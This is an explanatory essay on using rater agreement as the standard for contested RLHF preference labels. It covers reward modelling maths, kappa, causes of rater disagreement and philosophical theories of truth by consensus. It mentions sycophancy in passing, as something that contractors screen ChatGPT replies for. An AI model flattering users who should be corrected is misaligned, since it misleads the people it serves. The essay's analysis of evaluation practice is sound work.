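# Rater Consensus as the Reference Standard for Contested Preference Labels

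## What preference labels are and how rater agreement becomes their standard

AI developers train and test language models partly on the judgments of human raters. A preference label records one such judgment, either that one output is better than another or that a single output deserves a certain score. When raters disagree, developers usually keep the majority's answer and treat it as correct. This is reasonable enough when someone could look up the answer. The benefit is much less clear for a contested label, where informed, careful people disagree because their values differ or because they read the question differently.

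Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Winston Churchill was a good man. Reply A argues that on balance he was. Reply B describes both his leadership in 1940 and the Bengal famine of 1943, and leaves the user to decide. Five raters compare the two. Three prefer A because it answers the question, and two prefer B because they think a chatbot should not judge a man's character.

### From five raters to one number

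The main method for training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Where several raters judged the same outputs, developers then combine their rankings. Next, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

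Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters compare replies instead of writing them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Some interfaces use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, while others use an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the rater preferred one reply. The chosen reply is also only the better of the two shown, and both may be poor.

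Few preference datasets have several raters for every pair, as the Churchill example does. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two that do: MultiPref, with four, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. In PRISM, another well-known collection, each conversation has a single participant. As *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, this means no two people judge the same item, so the data cannot show disagreement between raters. If a developer had asked only one of the five Churchill raters, picked at random, the label would have been A with 60% probability and B with 40%, and neither label would have shown that the raters were split.

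Once all five raters have answered, the usual next step is to keep the most common judgment as the majority label and drop the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as standard practice for reward models. It is also common in neighbouring fields. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that use simple majority rule, 27 that bring in additional raters, eight that hold meetings to resolve disagreements and nine that discard the items on which raters disagreed. HelpSteer2's original release also left out samples with high disagreement. According to the survey, a single label is appropriate where the guidelines intend one interpretation, but counterproductive where the aim is to capture the range of human judgment. Under majority rule, the three-to-two split on the Churchill pair becomes "A", the same label a unanimous vote for A would have produced.

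The reward model has to turn comparisons into scores, and for this developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that it began as a way of matching players in games, and that the reason it should also suit replies to a prompt has remained unclear. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the formula in a few lines. Give each reply a positive strength, and let the chance that a judge picks A be A's share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and what remains is:

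P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. P is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when r_A is 2 higher than r_B.

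Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice recorded in the label. The loss falls as P rises.

The Churchill pair can enter this calculation in two ways. If all five labels go in, three for A and two for B, the average loss is lowest when P is exactly 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes reward modelling this way, as adjusting predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. If only the majority label goes in, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at a gap of 2. Other pairs in the data and short training runs keep the gap from growing without limit, but the majority label contains no information that would keep P at 0.6.

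One remedy is the soft label, which records the share of raters who preferred each reply. The Churchill pair would be labeled 0.6. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses soft labels. Its method requires at least two independent judgments of every reply, which rules out many open datasets.

Keeping every label may not be enough, though. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on aggregated five-point scores from HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between the rewards it gave the two replies in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and still 0.86 where most raters had called the pair a tie. Models trained on every rater's label instead still favoured one reply about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

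In the last step, the developers train the language model against these scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with; *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard version. Because replies like A score higher than replies like B, the language model shifts towards A's manner for everybody, including users who would have preferred B. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) they have the same problem. In that survey's account, the score produced by pooling many people's comparisons depends on who judged which pairs, how the developers recorded the labels and which loss they chose, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

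### Where human labels remain in use

As of 2026, human labels are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics list explicit criteria, and an AI judge assesses an answer against them and combines the results into one reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what unit tests and formal checkers can verify and subjective qualities such as helpfulness. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences are "what we reach for when there is no right answer".

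This division of labour probably makes contested labels a larger share of human raters' work, since questions with checkable answers can go to the checkers. Rubrics don't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide whether the rubric for questions about Churchill should include "gives a clear verdict" or "leaves the verdict to the user".

Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown, but the human part is not small. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Among other things, they look for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained.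 Human comparison is also a business. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people choose between two models' replies, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of launching a paid testing service, according to Lambert.

### What agreement measures

Once the developers have stored "A" for the Churchill pair, that label is a reference standard, the answer used to judge other answers right or wrong. By that standard, a reward model that scores B higher, an automated judge that picks B, and the two raters who chose B are all wrong.

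Coyne names two usual ways to check whether the standard is a good one. Developers can write their own answers and compare raters' labels with them, or measure how often raters agree with one another. The second check concerns rater consensus, which can mean anything from a bare majority to unanimity.

Agreement measures reliability, which is how far repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it, so it is perfectly reliable but not valid. Comparing it with four more scales from the same faulty batch would not help, because all five would show 72.

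*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If every rater has this weakness, they will agree more often.

Reliability still matters. A scale that reads 64 one minute and 75 the next is useless, so low agreement is a warning when there is one definite quantity to measure. But a word like "helpful" may not name one quantity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine three raters who take it to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each could answer consistently for months and pass a consistency test, yet at least two of them would be measuring something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that validity comes before aggregation, so developers should find out what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them.

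Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. If each picks reply A half the time, they would both pick A by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both pick B in another 0.25. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

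If each rater instead picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. The raters still agree on 70 pairs, but almost entirely because they both usually pick A. Each rater chose B on only 20 pairs, and they both chose B on five, compared with the four expected by chance.

The habit may be sound if A really was the better reply in most pairs, so a low kappa does not prove that raters are careless. Raters can also have a high kappa and still be wrong, because kappa is calculated only from their answers, and two raters with the same blind spot would score very well. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters but have the same limit.

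Coyne adds that agreement is the wrong check for some purposes. It makes sense when raters are all trying to match the same thing, such as a fact or the designers' policy. If their job is to represent the range of opinion in a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a developer who selects for agreement discards the differences the labels were meant to measure.

### Why raters differ

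A three-to-two split among raters can come from error, an unclear question or different values, and the stored label is the same in each case.

Error includes fatigue, misreading and indifference. One contractor told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. In Zhang and colleagues' samples of divided pairs, 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2 involved replies with mistakes, which some raters may have missed and others may have minded less. More raters, or better ones, can reduce this kind of disagreement.

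When raters disagree because a prompt or their instructions are unclear, a different fix is needed, and rewriting the unclear text may remove the disagreement. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In one reply, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server; in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. Underspecified prompts were involved in about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. As for instructions, Coyne observes that raters asked to judge whether an output is "harmless" often cannot tell whether to apply company policy, their personal views or the standards of the community.

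Neither repair removes disagreement that comes from different values. In one MultiPref pair, the user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One reply refused and the other engaged enthusiastically. Raters who fully understand the request can still disagree about which reply is better, and asking a thousand more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the split.

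Most of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found was more mundane than this. Length was a factor in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, though some pairs had more than one cause. When raters differ over length, as when they differ over moral convictions, no further fact would show either to be mistaken. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgment. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

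Real labels mix all of this together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values among the things that alignment labels reflect. It describes the Bradley–Terry model as useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures every source of variation. One of the three raters who preferred A may have read "good man" as "great leader", and the label would not show it.

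### Three claims about agreement

A developer who treats the majority label as correct could be relying on any of three claims. The constitutive claim is that agreement makes a judgment correct, so reply A is better because the raters agree that it is. The evidential claim is that agreement is evidence that a judgment is correct, where correctness does not depend on what the raters think. The authority claim is that agreement is a legitimate way to settle a question, whether or not the question has a correct answer.

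Coyne draws a similar distinction between evidence and authority. Raters can supply evidence, in which case what they say gives developers a reason to believe something. They can also have authority, which gives developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, namely a random or representative sample of the public to whom the developer has agreed to hand the decision. Coyne also describes a more limited role, in which raters only extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' opinion is then the standard, and they may overrule the raters whenever they like.

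The same three-to-two split counts differently under each claim. It is weak evidence that A is the better reply, but if it is treated as a vote, A wins, provided that the right people voted under fair rules. The constitutive claim is trivially true if the question is which reply most of these five raters prefer, but it is a much stronger claim if the question is which reply is better. Suppose two more raters both chose B. If a bare majority counts as agreement, the constitutive claim implies that B would then become the better reply, even though neither reply had changed.

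## Philosophical arguments on whether agreement can make a value judgment true

The claim that agreement can make a value judgment true is more plausible when it sets conditions on who has to agree and how they come to agree. Hardly any philosophers think that a group's agreement is enough by itself.

The oldest argument is the *consensus gentium*, or agreement of the peoples. Ancient writers argued that a belief shared by all peoples, such as belief in gods, should be accepted as true. They mostly treated the agreement as evidence, since nobody thought that believing in gods made them exist. To conclude that agreement makes a belief true, one would have to add that truth is nothing more than universal belief.

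Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, wrote in 1878 that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. By this definition, a belief that everyone holds today is false if further inquiry would overturn it.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) focused on the quality of the discussion. *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, a University of Groningen teaching slide, summarizes his theory as the claim that the true sentences are exactly those that people could successfully defend in a rational discussion. Everyone who might take part must have an equal chance to do so and to offer interpretations and justifications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he saw this ideal at work in early salons, where people discussed common concerns as equals, free of social and economic pressure,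 though probably never completely. Habermas later gave up this account for factual truth but kept a version of it for moral rightness.

On response-dependent accounts, whether something has a property depends on how people would react to it. A joke is offensive if and only if suitable people would be offended by it in suitable conditions, much as a tomato is red if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Because the condition concerns how people would react, a joke that nobody has heard yet can still be offensive.

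None of these versions makes reply A the better answer about Churchill just because three of five raters chose it. The vote wasn't unanimous, it didn't end any inquiry, and the raters never discussed the question. The vote could count directly only on a response-dependent account, and only if these five raters were suitable judges and "better" were a word that the account applies to.

### Knowledge as a social status

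In *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002), the philosopher Martin Kusch argues that ordinary agreement within a community turns a belief into knowledge. Faulkner (2006), in *Kusch, "Knowledge by Agreement"*, explains the idea through Kusch's example of marriage. A registrar makes a couple married by telling them that they are. Being married is a social status, which exists because people refer to it and recognise it. Kusch thinks knowledge is the same kind of status. When one person accepts what another tells them, the two become a small community of knowledge, and their agreement gives the belief that status. A person alone can claim to know something but cannot grant themselves the status.

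Faulkner takes the book's central thesis to be that a belief is justified if and only if the community believes it to be justified.

Kusch's main argument starts from the claim that a norm requires a difference between seeming right and being right. A person alone has only their own impressions to go on, and other people provide a check on those impressions. Kusch concludes that the collective "seems right" is "the most we can get in terms of an ...".

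The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a community, like an individual, has only its own impressions to go on. If an individual who can't be wrong isn't following a norm, neither is a community that can't be wrong. This objection is a serious problem for Kusch because it uses the same premise he used against the individual. The reviewer also points out that Robert Brandom, who likewise explains norms through social practice, insists that everyone in a community can agree on a point and still be mistaken.

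Faulkner has a more everyday objection. Suppose he sees a jar of beer in front of him and his companion refuses to believe it is there. Kusch could say that the refusal undermines Faulkner's claim to know the jar is there. But Faulkner can ignore the refusal if it is unreasonable, and whether it is unreasonable doesn't seem to depend on what anyone agrees on.

### A dissenter who was right

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall, working with Robin Warren, believed that bacteria caused them. In 1984 Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 the two men won the Nobel Prize. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* presents this as a case of misguided consensus. The case can also test the community thesis, because Marshall was nearly alone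 in his view.

That thesis implies that in 1983 Marshall's belief was unjustified and the acid theory was justified. Kusch also explains truth through agreement, which would make the acid theory true in 1983 too. It is then hard to say what the experiment achieved. It seems to have given other researchers a reason to change their minds, and they must have had that reason before they changed them.

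Kusch allows that a community may later reclassify its earlier judgments as incorrect. The Notre Dame review questions whether his view permits this. Its example is the old consensus, now rejected, that heavenly bodies move in unchanging circles. Both the old and new beliefs could be true in their time only if the planets had changed how they move, and they didn't. If instead the words have changed meaning, then ancient and modern astronomers never disagreed. The natural conclusion is that the ancients were wrong, so their agreement didn't make their belief true.

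Koons (2021), in *Knowledge as a collective status*, gives a social account of knowledge that allows for dissenters. Koons argues that when people say somebody knows something, they are in effect saying "we know it", and that they say so to keep the community in agreement on true beliefs and on methods that produce them. Such a statement can be legitimate even when few people share the belief. Koons adds that any judgment about what is true is fallible and relies on the community's present concepts. This account would let Marshall's supporters claim knowledge in 1983, but it would weaken the constitutive claim, since agreement becomes the purpose of the statement rather than what makes it correct.

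### Can the thesis apply to itself?

The community thesis is itself a belief, so by its own standard it is justified only if the community believes it is, and few philosophers believe that. A defender can reply that it is justified within the smaller group of people who accept it. This reply is consistent, but it gives people outside that group no reason to accept the thesis.

A worse problem appears if the thesis is meant as a definition. G. E. Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, considered the theory that calling an action right means only that somebody thinks it right. Apply this to the Churchill pair. Suppose "reply A is better" means "most raters believe that reply A is better". The words "reply A is better" appear again inside the definition, so replace them with what they are supposed to mean:

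Most raters believe that most raters believe that reply A is better.

If "this reply is better" means "raters think this reply is better", the definition contains the phrase it is supposed to define, and substituting the definition again only makes the sentence longer. Moore concluded that a person who held such a belief would be believing nothing at all. Raters who took the definition literally would have no question about the replies to answer, and each could only guess what the others would guess.

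The regress stops if the definition describes the attitude without using the word being defined. A banknote is money because people accept it in payment, and "accept it in payment" doesn't mention money. Moore pointed out that theories defining "right" in terms of feelings avoid the regress in the same way, because having a feeling towards an action is different from judging it right. "Offensive" can therefore mean "likely to make people feel offended", and "preferred" can mean "the one most raters liked more".

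Moore also objected to theories that treat a value judgment as a statement about a society's feelings. A man may be certain that his society disapproves of an action and still think it right. Likewise, the two raters who chose B could learn that they had lost the vote and still think B better without contradicting themselves, so by "better" they don't mean "what most of us like".

Moore recognized that his argument shows only that people who call something right are not thinking that their society approves of it. Whatever a society approves of might still always be right, though he thought this would be a curious coincidence. A defender of the view that rightness is social approval might reply today that the two could be the same thing even if nobody has that in mind, just as water is H₂O even though people talked about it for thousands of years before chemistry. This is a fair reply to the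 argument about meaning. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and someone who identifies rightness with approval has to explain the many cases in which a society seems to have approved of something terrible.

### When knowledge explains agreement

Miller's own approach is to ask why people agree. If the best explanation is that they know something, their agreement is good evidence for what they agree on. The same reasoning leads someone who finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard to conclude that there is a mouse.

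Agreement is evidence that a judgment is true only if other explanations for the agreement can be ruled out. People can be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They can share a bias, or have different biases that lead to the same answer. They can also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe levels, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

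Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Social calibration:** the people who agree use the same standards of evidence, the same formalism and the same basic picture of what they are studying.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence support the view, and all seem to agree.
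- **Social diversity:** the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests.

Calibration rules out agreement on words alone. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates accepted a document whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", each country could interpret in its own way. Miller doesn't require complete agreement on interpretation, though. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, but it is enough that they all use the same mathematics. Raters who compare replies for "helpfulness" have nothing comparable to keep their interpretations consistent.

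Miller also discusses Steve Fuller's distinction between an essential consensus, in which a group decides together by shared standards, and an accidental one, in which each person reaches the same belief alone and for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example of the accidental kind is an opinion poll, because pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way. Miller agrees that only an essential consensus can rest on knowledge. A preference dataset looks much more like the poll, because the five Churchill raters never adopted a joint position and none needed to know about the others.

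The condition about evidence explains why the number of people who agree adds little by itself. A thousand followers who repeat what their guru says are no more credible than the guru, but a pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is probably real. Miller requires only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because scientists have no neutral procedure for weighing one kind against another. Raters on the same pair all look at the same two replies, usually with the same instructions, so five votes are closer to one observation repeated five times than to five different kinds of evidence.

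To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both epidemiology and chemistry. Then it turns out tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. A mixed group also protects against influences that nobody has thought of.

Aviezer Tucker argued that a large, varied and uncoerced group is unlikely to agree unless its members know something. Miller replies that even such a group needs these checks, because unrelated biases sometimes line up, as they did against the bacterial theory of ulcers. An eminent researcher had written the paper that seemed to refute the theory, the physiology of the time suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from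 a single course of antibiotics.

Miller adds that wide agreement is almost guaranteed once each person leans strongly one way, whatever makes them lean. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of believing something, the chance that all 100 believe it is only about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. If most raters like longer replies, they will mostly agree on pairs where one reply is longer. The jury theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities, does not protect against a bias that makes most voters wrong.

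All of this assumes there is something to know. Miller writes about science, where that is seldom in doubt. A developer who wants to use a majority of raters as evidence about a contested label first has to say what their agreement would be evidence of.

### Moral salience

Before people can weigh a moral consideration, they have to notice it. The Kant scholar Barbara Herman argues that Kant's theory needs to explain how they do this. Kant asks people to state the principle behind an action and then check whether everyone could act on it. Someone who describes their plan as "getting money for the rent", and doesn't notice that it involves lying to a friend, will test the wrong principle.

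Herman holds that people notice what matters morally through what she calls rules of moral salience. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x is an ordinary feature such as lying, stealing or helping someone. Which features count as salient depends on Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people always to treat humanity as an end.

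Tsu doubts that any list could be long enough. Wearing yellow shoelaces normally has no moral importance, but it does if you promised your girlfriend you would wear them on a date. Herman could answer that the shoelaces matter only because of the promise, so the rule about promises covers them. Tsu replies that a tired person may sincerely hold the rule and still fail to notice the shoelaces, so having the rule isn't enough. Following John McDowell, he argues that moral sensitivity doesn't need rules. On both views, though, a fact can matter even when the person concerned has missed it.

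On a consensus account, a fact is morally salient in a community if and only if the community treats it as mattering. This idea has some appeal because children learn what to notice from the adults around them, and different communities notice different things.

In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, 50 are servants who sleep in unheated attics. The other 950 are asked what matters morally when a family decides where to put a winter guest, and they mention hospitality, the guest's rank and the price of coal. Nobody mentions that the servants are cold. Then one woman starts to say that the servants being cold matters.

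On the consensus account, what she says is false until she persuades enough people. Until then, she is also wrong to say that her neighbours are overlooking something, because there is nothing yet for them to overlook. If she does persuade them, her claim becomes true, but she can't have discovered it, and the cold was still no reason against the attics the winter before. This is the moral reformer objection, the moral counterpart of Marshall's case.

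A defender of the consensus account can reply that the reformer can appeal to other things the society agrees on. These families light a fire when their own children are cold, and a servant's cold feels the same. Many reformers do argue this way. But the appeal works only because the society's beliefs are inconsistent. If everyone agreed that cold matters only when a family member feels it, the reformer would have no inconsistency to expose, and the consensus account could not fault the society for its callousness.

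Herman's rules don't have this problem, since Kant's formula of humanity covers servants whether or not anyone thinks of them. But the formula is disputed, so someone has to defend it. The objection doesn't depend on Kant, however, because anyone who thinks the cold mattered before the reformer spoke has already rejected the consensus account.

A strict relativist can consistently reject this and say that "overlooked" only expresses how a later society feels about an earlier one. But then a developer could never find that raters had missed something, only that other raters would have answered differently. If the raters came from the 950, their labels on questions about guest rooms could be unanimous, and no measure of agreement would detect the omission.

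### Testing whether models notice what matters

Researchers who study the moral abilities of language models have mostly used agreement as their reference standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, ranging from crowdworkers' answers to expert opinion. Only 23 tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and some of those did so only indirectly, by changing the scenario and observing how the verdict responded. All but one collected verdicts.

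Snoswell and colleagues also found that almost every test case came with the relevant facts already picked out. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. In the attic example, a test question that read "The servants are cold. Does this matter?" would already include the fact the reformer had to notice.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that ground truth is unattainable in moral evaluation, "outside of extreme cases". They reason that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Researchers would have to combine these people's judgments to get one correct answer, but different methods of combining them give different answers, there is no agreed way to choose between the methods, and the result may be inconsistent.

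This is a good argument against the view that votes can make a moral judgment true. It is a weaker argument that there is no moral truth, since reasonable people also disagree about difficult questions in history and medicine. The exception for extreme cases also matters, because if some moral answers are simply correct, something other than a vote must make them correct, and it isn't obvious why that would apply only to extreme cases.

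Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable instead of comparing it with ground truth. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and have adequate reasons behind them, and it should treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. This would suit the Churchill pair, where both replies are defensible. But somebody has to set the acceptable range, and if researchers set it by asking the 950, the reformer's verdict falls outside it.

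The same group has tested directly how well models pick out relevant features. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave 12 moral scenarios from published research to six models and a group of lay people. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and said, among other things, which one better identified the morally salient features. Four of the six models beat the lay answers. The best, GPT-4o, scored the equivalent of winning about 58% of comparisons.

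For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models now did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people.

Crowdworkers judged the answers in both experiments, and on average about 73% of them sided with the majority on each comparison. So the experiments show whose lists of features the crowd found better. An answer that named something the crowd had never thought of might have earned no credit. The result for philosophers is therefore hard to interpret, since they may be no better than anyone else at noticing what matters, or they may be better in ways that lay judges don't recognise. The researchers also picked the best human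 answer for each scenario, which raised the standard the models had to meet.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tried to evaluate models without crowd judges. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added noise, such as unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs. Eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. A program then scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. A model that reliably identifies the relevant features should produce much the same list both times.

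All eight did, with average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, and the researchers can't rule out that some of those changes were moral differences their measure was too coarse to detect. The measure can at least detect large failures, because a much smaller model scored near or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions.

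These results are more encouraging than those from 2025, though they come from a different kind of test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from two months later, still counts models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence. Kilov and colleagues themselves say stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that learned from the 950 families would leave the servants' cold off both lists and score very well. The 2026 test also relies on earlier comparisons with human answers to show that models do well on the clean cases, so it still starts from human judgment.

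### What a defender can say

One reply to the reformer objection is to idealise the raters. On this version, a judgment is correct because well-informed and impartial people would agree on it after proper discussion. Habermas (1998) has in mind a discussion in which each person's "yes" or "no" can take everyone's interests into account. The servants would have an equal chance to speak, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing that their cold doesn't matter, so this version gets the attic case right.

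But nobody has recorded that agreement. Raters work alone, for pay, and often quickly, and they can't question one another's reasons. Their labels might be evidence of what they would conclude in better conditions, but the developer would have to show this, and by then the claim that agreement makes a value judgment true plays no part in choosing the label. Peirce's version has the same problem, because no one can check what inquirers would agree on at the end of inquiry.

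The idealised account also has to say what makes a rater "suitable". If suitable raters are those who notice what matters, their agreement only reflects what already matters and doesn't determine it. They could instead be defined as people who are calm, consistent and know all the non-moral facts, but then nothing guarantees that they will agree, or that they will care about servants. Five people could know everything about Churchill's part in the Bengal famine and still disagree about whether he was a good man.

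Another reply is to widen the group. Moore considered a theory on which an action is right if most of mankind generally has a certain feeling towards actions of that kind. This avoids an awkward result of theories about single societies, that the same action can be both right and wrong because two societies feel differently about it. But it doesn't help the reformer, because the 50 servants would still be heavily outvoted if they were added to the 950, and a worldwide majority can overlook people too. Requiring unanimity would give the servants a veto, but it would also leave most contested labels with no correct answer. And some of those who suffer, such as infants and animals, can't join any group. A wider group may well have a better right to decide, which is what Coyne means by giving raters authority, but that doesn't mean it can't be wrong.

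The most promising reply is to limit the constitutive claim to concepts that depend on people's attitudes, such as funniness and offensiveness. A joke that nobody could ever find funny plausibly isn't funny. The claim may well be true of such concepts, and it avoids Moore's regress because amusement and offence are reactions we can describe without first deciding what is funny or offensive.

However, the claim covers much less, and it doesn't obviously extend to cruelty or injustice. Tsu objects to Hume's view that moral properties are sentiments, remarking that a killing still seems wrong even if nobody has any negative feeling about it. Even "offensive" can mean either that something causes offence or that people would be right to take offence, and counting reactions can establish only the first. The developer also has to decide whose reactions count. If a slur targets a group to which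 one of five raters belongs, the other four may sincerely agree that it is harmless, but their agreement shows only that it didn't offend them.

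## What published training pipelines take rater agreement to show

Whether raters should agree depends on what the developer hired them to do. Early RLHF papers rarely state this explicitly, but how the developers hired, instructed and checked their raters gives a fair indication.

### What a rater's answer is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension (applying the designers' judgment), evidence (of a fact, or of what a community thinks) and authority (deciding for the public). Each role calls for a different way of running the work, illustrated here by questions a developer might ask about the Churchill pair.

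| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which reply fits company policy better? | Against the designers' own labels, or against one another | Majority label |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Which reply gets the history right? | Against one another | Usually the majority label |
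| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which reply would most people prefer? | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' labels | Keep the shares, such as 60–40 |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | As a representative of the public, which reply should the chatbot give? | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' labels | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

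Agreement is a sensible check in the first two rows, where the raters are all trying to find the same answer. If company policy says the chatbot should not judge historical figures, reply B is right, and three votes for A mean the raters misread the policy or the policy is badly written.

Coyne's advice to avoid agreement measures when studying a community's views seems too broad. It is right if each rater reports a personal preference, because disagreement is then part of the result. But "Which reply would most people prefer?" has one correct answer, so if raters disagree, at least some of them are wrong.

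Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because choosing raters who match the designers removes the independence that gives representatives their standing. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict counts both because it is likely to be right and because randomly chosen citizens reached it. Extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as the community's view of what is offensive. In that case, they should hire people who know that standard.

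### Matching the researchers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest case of extension. In it, OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. While training the raters, they showed them which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

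On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a rater matched a researcher about as well as another researcher did. Raters can hardly extend the researchers' judgments more faithfully than that, but the 73% also means that "our judgments" was not a single standard. When the researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Perhaps discussion brought out things some of them had missed, or perhaps some gave way to their colleagues. Either way, if discussion made that much difference for summaries of Reddit posts, one person's undiscussed label is an unreliable record of what the designers think about anything harder.

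Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could cover more of them. Excluding raters with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

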